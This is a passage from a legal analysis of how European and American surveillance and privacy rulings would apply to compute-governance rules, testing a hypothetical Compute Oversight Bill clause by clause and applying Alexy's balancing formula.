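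This ruling is the most useful one for assessing software that infers from chip readings whether a customer is training a model. The directive already required a person to check every automated match, and the Court had good reason to insist on this, since at least five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be of no interest. The telemetry software would do slightly better, with three false flags in four on the figures given earlier. The judges also excluded self-learning systems, which can change their own criteria without human approval, partly because passengers could never find out why the system had flagged them. A classifier that is trained once, tested and frozen may still be acceptable, but one that retrains itself on customers' data would be hard to defend wherever the customer is a person.

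### Secret surveillance

In the schemes discussed so far, everybody knew the companies were storing data. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so the people affected cannot complain, and judges have had to ask what can replace a complaint.

After Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, journalists and rights groups challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications from undersea cables. The intelligence agency GCHQ filtered the traffic with search terms, stored the results, usually for no more than two years, and let analysts read a selection. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that such a system can be lawful. According to Milford (2021), a barrister, states have wide discretion over the type of system but less over its safeguards.

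The Court requires the law to specify eight things: the grounds for interception, whose communications can be intercepted, how interception is authorised, how analysts select and use material, what rules apply when they share it, how long interception can last and when the data must be deleted, who supervises it, and who reviews it afterwards. Britain failed on authorisation. A minister signed the warrants, but the Court required approval from a body independent of the government. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of search term, and analysts could search for a named individual without prior approval.

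The Court approved of Britain's remedy, which let anyone who suspected surveillance complain to a special tribunal without having to prove it. It thought this could protect people better than a duty to notify them. The judges in Luxembourg have relied more on notifying people. A compute rule that lets officials look at customer files in secret would need either a tribunal like this or a duty to notify, and the tribunal is the better choice if telling the customer would warn a smuggler.

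Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached similar conclusions about the police. The federal criminal police act allowed officers investigating terrorism to secretly bug homes, search computers remotely, intercept calls and collect traffic data, targeting suspects and sometimes people around them. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) accepted these powers in principle but found several of them disproportionate as designed. The act set too low a threshold in places, protected confidential relationships badly and had weak deletion rules. It also failed to require full logs, regular reports to parliament and the public, and independent audits, which the judges wanted at least every two years.

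The judgment is also the leading authority on reusing data. Officials may use data for a new purpose, including data collected by another official, only if the law would have let them collect it for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Parliament amended the act, and in October 2024 the Court struck down part of the new version too, including a power to keep data on people accused of crimes in a shared police database without a good enough reason in each case.

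### A locked fence in Albany

American judges have no such list, but security measures helped a state win the most relevant American case. In 1972 New York began requiring doctors to send the state a copy of every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, such as opium derivatives and amphetamines. The form gave the patient's name, address and age, the drug and the dose, and about 100,000 arrived each month. Patients and doctors sued because some patients, fearing that the state would label them addicts, were giving up medicines they needed.

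In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York law that required the state to record patients' prescriptions for certain drugs, and it described the state's precautions in some detail. Staff kept the forms in a room behind a locked wire fence with an alarm, and ran the computer offline so that no terminal outside the room could read the data. The state destroyed the forms after five years. Anyone who disclosed a patient's identity faced up to a year in prison. Seventeen employees and 24 investigators had access to the files, and neither New York nor two other states with similar systems had experienced a leak.

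The ruling differs from the European cases in two ways. The lower court had struck the law down because New York could not show that it needed patients' names, which had helped in only two investigations in 20 months. The justices replied that a state may experiment, and that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it proves unnecessary. The EU Court of Justice would probably have struck the law down on the same evidence. The justices also declined to say that the Constitution protects people against disclosure of such data. They wrote only that the duty to prevent it "arguably has its roots in the Constitution", and left open how they would rule on a system without comparable security.

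*Whalen* gives a government good reason to build safeguards into a compute rule but does not specify which ones are required. In 2025, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned the same way about company ownership reports. By contrast, California's experience with charities' donor lists shows that a state cannot rely on promises of confidentiality after it has leaked its files.

### From rulings to clauses

| Safeguard | Ruling behind it | Clause a compute rule would need |
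|---|---|---|
| Clear legal basis | *Digital Rights Ireland* | The statute itself lists the data fields, the threshold and who must report |
| Trigger linked to the risk | *Tele2 Sverige*, *SpaceNet* | A floor in FLOP or TPP, with published reasons and a yearly review |
| Purpose limits | German police act ruling | Use for export control or AI safety only; other agencies receive data only if they could have demanded it themselves |
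| Retention period | Passenger-records ruling | A separate period for each field, short for access logs, with automatic deletion |
| Independent approval before access | *Tele2 Sverige*, *Big Brother Watch* | A judge or independent body approves the opening of a customer's file; in an emergency, approval follows within days |
| Security | German retention ruling, *Whalen* | Encrypted and separate storage, two-person access, unalterable logs, criminal penalties for leaks |
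| Notice | *Tele2 Sverige* | Officials tell the customer they opened its file, unless a judge allows delay |
| Remedy | *Big Brother Watch* | A tribunal hears complaints without proof of surveillance and can order deletion |
| Outside oversight | German police act ruling, 2024 address ruling | Independent audits at least every two years, with public reports |

The remedy in the table is for customers. A provider that receives a demand also needs a remedy, and in the United States *Patel* requires pre-compliance review.

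European courts give some safeguards more weight than others. They have excused a missing safeguard when the data were limited, as in *Breyer*, where the judges accepted SIM registration even though a court did not have to approve each request for data. They have been much stricter about publishing personal data. In September 2026 the Court of Justice applied the reasoning of *WM and Sovim* to shareholders, ruling against a Latvian law that let unidentified users download the personal details of every shareholder in a public company (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026)). A public register of chip owners would face the same problem wherever an owner is an individual.

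After *Podchasov*, no safeguard on the list is likely to make up for weakening every customer's encryption.

The order in which a drafter adopts the clauses also matters. Deletion dates, logs and audits are inexpensive and do not weaken the scheme. Agencies resist independent approval and a trigger most, because approval slows officials down and a trigger excludes some customers entirely. These are also the two safeguards whose absence has most often led courts to strike down European laws.

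### Where the rulings fit badly

Almost all these cases concerned whole populations. The EU's retention directive covered some 500 million people, while a duty to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP covers a few dozen developers at most. The judges demanded strong safeguards because the stored data could reveal anyone's private life, which a FLOP count does not. A company objecting to the reporting duty would rely on its business and property rights, and the court would look to cases about inspecting companies, such as *Deutsche Bahn* and *Bernh Larsen*, which set a lower standard.

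In *Tele2 Sverige*, the trigger for monitoring had to connect a person with serious crime, but training a large model does not make a developer a suspect. A court would instead ask how well the compute threshold tracks the danger. That can be harder to show than a high crime rate at a railway station, because models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform similarly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched a model trained with more than ten times its compute.

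The short retention periods for phone data do not suit reports on AI training either. Investigators seldom need a phone record after a few months, but a model can stay in use for years, and so can the chips that trained it. If a developer conceals a dangerous run in 2027 and an accident reveals it in 2030, a report that officials deleted after ten weeks will not help investigators. Keeping a report until the developer withdraws the model would be easy to justify. The log of a customer's internet addresses is much closer to phone data and should be deleted as quickly.

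Watertight separation, the technique that made address storage acceptable in 2024, works badly when there are few firms. Keeping names apart from the other data protects people because millions of others have similar records. Only a handful of companies in the world run 29,000 H100s on a single job, so anyone in the industry could identify the company behind an anonymous entry for such a cluster. The regulator also needs to link the data to learn who is training what, and where. A government could use watertight separation for the addresses of ordinary cloud customers, but not for the reports it most wants to read.

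Published statistics raise the same difficulty. A police force can announce, without harming any investigation, that it requested 40,000 phone records. If an AI regulator announced that it had opened two customer files in Spain, the companies concerned might well guess that the files were theirs. Auditors could give parliament the figures in confidence and publish them after a year or two.

Judicial approval and notice are much less useful when a developer files its own report. The firm knows what it sent, and the regulator already has the document, so there is no access for a judge to approve. Safeguards have to apply later, when the regulator wants to pass the report to the police, the tax authorities or an allied government. The German test for reusing data suits that step well.

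Security, by contrast, matters more for a compute register than for phone records. A leak of phone records does some harm to many people. A register of the largest clusters, with their addresses and the models they trained, would be very useful to a single hostile intelligence service, which would need to steal it only once. The arrangements in *Whalen*, with an offline machine in a locked room and 41 people with access, would be a reasonable model for a file that small.

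The cases on population-wide monitoring apply almost in full to any rule that reaches ordinary customers. If a student rents one chip for an evening, a record of her name, card number, internet address and hours of use is the kind of personal data the Court of Justice had in mind. A two-tier statute would reflect this. The largest users would file short reports under a few strict secrecy rules, and if the government insists on covering small accounts at all, the complete list of safeguards would apply to them.

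## How would one bill fare, clause by clause?

The Compute Oversight Bill is hypothetical. The purpose stated in its opening section is to prevent anyone from using AI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the US Congress and the parliament of an EU country both pass it, word for word.

| Clause of the invented bill | Likely result in a US court | Likely result under the four-stage test |
|---|---|---|
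| (a) Cloud providers must identify every customer and keep a file on each | Survives, provided clause (e) falls | Fails at necessity |
| (b) Every data-centre chip must report its exact location every hour | Probably survives | Probably fails at necessity |
| (c) Developers must notify the government within two weeks of a training run above 10^26 FLOP | Very likely survives | Passes |
| (d) Cloud providers must judge whether a customer's model could be misused, and report their view | Fails | Fails at necessity |
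| (e) Providers must keep these records for five years and show them to any police officer who asks | The five years survive; the open access fails | Fails at necessity |

### The customer file and the police: clauses (a) and (e)

Clause (a) would survive in the United States under *Shultz* because the provider keeps the file, but only if officials need a subpoena to see it. Clause (e) removes that protection, so an American judge would consider it first. It fails under *Patel* because a provider has no chance to contest a demand, and with clause (e) struck down, clause (a) would survive. The five-year retention period would not be a problem, since New York kept its prescription forms for as long in *Whalen*.

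A European court would strike down clause (a) because limiting the rule to large accounts would still identify the same powerful models and spare nearly every customer. Clause (e) would also fail because no independent body approves the police's access. The storage period would need a justification too, since the Court of Justice did not accept keeping data on air passengers in general for five years.

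A better clause (a) would cover customers who rent at least 100 H100s, or their equivalent, for 30 days, and would list the fields in the file: name, address, owners and means of payment. A better clause (e) would set a separate retention period for each kind of record. Identity files might be kept for a year after the account closes, and training notices for as long as the model is in use. Officials would need a subpoena that the provider could contest, and a judge's approval to open a particular customer's file.

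### Hourly reports: clause (b)

An American company would probably lose a challenge to clause (b) because it has little reason to expect privacy about which building houses its servers. *Thompson v. Wilson* upheld far closer tracking of lobster boats, and the fishermen who won in *Mexican Gulf Fishing* relied on limits in a statute that Congress could write differently here. The most likely exception is a person who runs a data-centre chip at home.

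Clause (b) probably fails the four-stage test because neither hourly reports nor exact locations help to catch smugglers. A million chips reporting hourly would send 8.76 billion reports a year, against 365 million if each reported once a day, and the extra reports would add almost nothing. The demand for exact locations is harder to justify, because neither timed signals nor satellites can supply them reliably. This prediction is less firm than the one for clause (a), because a company could rely only on its property and business rights, which European judges give the state more room to limit.

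The redraft would require owners to declare the addresses of sites with more than 100 chips. Each chip would answer a timed signal once a day, and a failed check would lead to a question and then, if necessary, a visit.

### Facts and guesses: clauses (c) and (d)

A ruling on climate reporting comes close to deciding both of these clauses. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit explained why it had suspended one of California's two climate laws a year earlier. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report greenhouse gas emissions from sources they own or control (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from their suppliers, customers and others in the chain (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to describe their climate-related financial risks. A divided panel let Scope 1 and 2 reporting continue,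 but held that Scope 3 reporting and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment.

The judges treated the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. They accepted that the law would help, citing studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by roughly 7 to 8 per cent.

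Clause (c) would survive because it requires a developer to report only a few facts about its own operations. Two differences from the climate figures would still make it harder to defend. A confidential notice may not count as commercial speech, so the government might have to rely on national security to pass strict scrutiny. There are also no studies showing that such notices reduce any danger, though officials could start to build that evidence by recording what they did with each one.

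In Europe, clause (c) passes because it requires only a short report and the threshold limits that duty to a handful of developers. But it is poorly drafted, because it doesn't specify when the "two weeks" begin. If they are counted from the end of the training run, the notice gives no warning. Even if they are counted from the start, a developer with 200,000 H100s would finish 10^26 FLOP in about 14 days (10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 million seconds), so the notice could arrive as training ended. A better clause would count from when the developer reserves the chips, keep the notice confidential and state that training may go ahead in the meantime.

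Clause (d) fails in an American court because it makes a company give an opinion about somebody else's product, which combines the faults of Scope 3 and SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have had to collect Scope 3 figures from its suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. The judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify the duty when California could have encouraged voluntary reports or made its own estimates. A cloud provider would likewise have to ask the customer what the model can do or guess from the chips' power readings. The judges ruled against SB 261 because it demanded predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments on a politically contested subject. Misuse of AI is less partisan than climate policy, as a government would point out, but a forecast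 of what a stranger's model might do is no less speculative.

The climate ruling is preliminary, and the losing side can ask for a rehearing or Supreme Court review. Clause (d) would still be vulnerable if the ruling were overturned, because the earlier decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* supports the same conclusion. Under the four-stage test, the clause fails because officials could ask the developer, who knows the model, instead of making a landlord report on its tenant.

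Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie the disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. Following the first and third suggestions would save most of clause (d). The provider would report the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates of any job above the threshold. The developer would supply the results of safety tests it had already run, and officials would judge the risk themselves.

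### Weighing clause (a) with Alexy's formula

Every clause that failed the four-stage test failed at necessity, so the final balancing stage has not yet mattered. It would matter if the drafters of clause (a) named a second purpose, stopping foreign hackers who rent servers. A floor of 100 chips would miss most of them, so the clause could pass necessity. A judge would then have to weigh the privacy of millions of customers against the harm the checks might prevent.

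Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, proposed a formula for this step:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns the right and the bottom line the aim. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. A is how important the right or the aim is in the abstract, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. If W is more than 1, the right outweighs the aim and the measure is unconstitutional, and if W is less than 1, the measure stands.

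Alexy gives I one of three values: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. In his example from the German Constitutional Court, a duty to print health warnings on tobacco is a light interference with the producers' freedom, while a ban on tobacco would be a serious one. R is 1 if the assumptions are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are merely plausible and 1/4 if they are only not evidently false.

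Treat an identity file on every cloud customer as a moderate interference (2), and foreign hacking as a serious threat (4). Suppose that privacy and security matter equally in the abstract, so that the two As cancel. The interference is certain, so R₁ is 1. Whether the checks would stop many hackers is merely plausible, so R₂ is 1/2. Then:

W = 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1

This is a stalemate, and Alexy holds that a stalemate leaves the choice to the legislature, so clause (a) would stand. If the evidence were so weak that the government's assumption was no better than "not evidently false", R₂ would drop to 1/4, W would be 2, and the clause would fail. A Canadian court might not uphold the clause in a stalemate, since the state there bears the burden of proof at every stage.

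Alexy found the same numbers in a real case. In 1994 the German Constitutional Court upheld the ban on cannabis, although it was uncertain whether the ban protected public health. The judges called the legislature's assumptions only "maintainable". With R₂ at 1/2 and the aim at its maximum of 4, the ban could survive only if the interference with liberty was no more than 2. By the formula, then, the court treated the ban as at most a moderate interference, though it never said so.

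The main objection is that the inputs are opinions presented as numbers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standards for this weighing exist, so judges weigh arbitrarily or out of habit. Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Niels Petersen made the more technical objection that an arbitrary choice of scale can decide the result. Clause (a) shows that he was right. If the three grades were worth 1, 2 and 3, the same judgments would give 2 ÷ (3 × 1/2), about 1.33, and the clause would fail. If the grades were worth 1, 3 and 9, they would give 3 ÷ (9 × 1/2), about 0.67, and it would pass comfortably.

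Alexy chose a scale that doubles because he thinks a right should resist more and more strongly as the interference grows. He answers the general objection by saying that the real premises are judgments, and the numbers only illustrate how the judgments fit together. A judge still has to give reasons for calling an interference moderate, and others can attack those reasons. Borowski answers Petersen directly in *On Apples and Oranges*. He adds that a court needs to know only which side weighs more, not by how much, and that sorting things into light, moderate and serious is nearly as easy to justify as ranking them.

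Borowski's answer works as long as the evidence on both sides is equally good. Once a judge discounts the aim for weak evidence, the size of the discount matters, and a ranking does not supply it. The tie over clause (a) depends on assuming that one step down in evidence weakens the government's case exactly as much as one step down in importance, and nobody has offered a reason for that assumption. The formula is more useful for identifying what the parties disagree about than for deciding who wins. For clause (a), it shows that the government would gain most from better evidence, because it can hardly claim that the threat is graver than "serious".

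### When only part of the bill fails

If a court finds clauses (d) and (e) unlawful, it has to decide whether to sever them, which means striking them out and leaving the rest in force. American judges ask whether the remaining provisions can work on their own and whether the legislature would have wanted them without the severed clauses. A drafter can help by including a clause that says the legislature would want the remaining provisions to stay in force.

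This question is unresolved in California, where the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether SB 253 can survive without Scope 3 and sent the issue back to the trial court. WilmerHale warns that the Scope 1 and 2 duties could also fall if the trial judge finds that it cannot, although the first reports were due the day after the ruling. The invented bill is easier to divide because its other clauses don't depend on the provider's opinion in clause (d). *Patel* also struck down police inspections of hotel registers while leaving the registers in place.

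European courts do not always judge storage and access separately. In its 2010 ruling on telephone data, the German Constitutional Court accepted the storage itself but struck down the duty to store because the rules around it were defective. A European government that redrafted clause (a) perfectly but left clause (e) unchanged might therefore lose both clauses.

Reading down is a gentler remedy, in which judges give a broad provision a narrower meaning that the constitution allows, as the Court of Justice did with passenger records. They could save clause (c) by reading "within two weeks" as two weeks from the start of the run, and limit clause (b) to chips installed in data centres, which would exempt chips in a freelancer's flat. They could not save clause (e) this way, because "any police officer who asks" cannot be read more narrowly. American federal judges have more freedom to read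 down an act of Congress than a state law, because state courts decide what state law means.

A court can also suspend its ruling, so that an unlawful provision stays in force while the legislature replaces it. Canada's Supreme Court did this in *Ontario v. G* (2020), which concerned a sex offender register that gave people found not criminally responsible no way to earn removal. It gave Ontario 12 months to change the law but immediately exempted the man who had sued. The German court's 2016 ruling on police surveillance left most of the defective powers in force until mid-2018, with extra limits in the meantime. A judge who found clause (b) too intrusive might likewise keep a reduced version in force, so that checks on smuggling did not lapse for a year.

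Courts have much less room to suspend a ruling against the customer file if EU law governs it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a national court may not keep an unlawful data-retention law in force for a transitional period. American courts only occasionally suspend their constitutional rulings. They usually order officials to stop enforcing the provision, and a higher court can put that order on hold during an appeal.

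### Attacking the whole bill at once

A cloud company might prefer to avoid this sorting and ask a judge to strike down the entire bill before it takes effect. Americans call this a facial challenge, as opposed to an as-applied challenge, in which a claimant objects only to how the law affects it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows how hard a facial challenge is to win.

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media companies remove or rank their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court ruled for NetChoice and another ruled against it. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had looked at everything the laws covered. The judges and the parties had focused on Facebook's News Feed, but the laws might also reach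 direct messages, Gmail's filters, reviews on Etsy or payments through Venmo, and the constitutional answer could differ for each.

Outside free speech, a facial challenger normally has to show that the law would not be valid in any circumstances, or that it lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep". In First Amendment cases, the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. A court therefore has to work out what the law covers and which applications are unlawful before it can compare the two groups. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) cancelled an order that NetChoice had won against a Mississippi law, because the trial judge had not made the detailed factual findings that *Moody* requires.

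Under these rules, an attack on the whole invented bill would fail, and the clauses would fare differently:

- A facial attack on clause (a) would fail because a file on a company renting 10,000 chips is plainly lawful, whatever one thinks of a file on a student.
- Clause (b) would also survive, leaving the person with a chip at home to bring an as-applied case.
- Clause (c) might burden a small non-profit laboratory whose notice revealed its supporters, but that is one awkward application among many ordinary ones.
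- Clause (d) is open to attack because it demands the same kind of opinion from every provider. Six weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's child-safety assessments on their face for that reason.
- Clause (e) is vulnerable too, since *Patel* allowed a facial challenge under the Fourth Amendment and disregarded searches that would have been lawful anyway, such as those with a warrant or consent.

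An as-applied case needs facts about the claimant. A federal judge faulted xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry when the company asked him to block California's training-data law, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A provider challenging clause (a) would do better to show what its own checks cost, how many customers it lost and which of those customers had nothing to do with AI.

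Challenging a whole statute is much easier in Germany. A quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law before it has harmed anyone, and people directly affected by a surveillance law can file a complaint against the law itself. The court can then examine all five clauses in one case.
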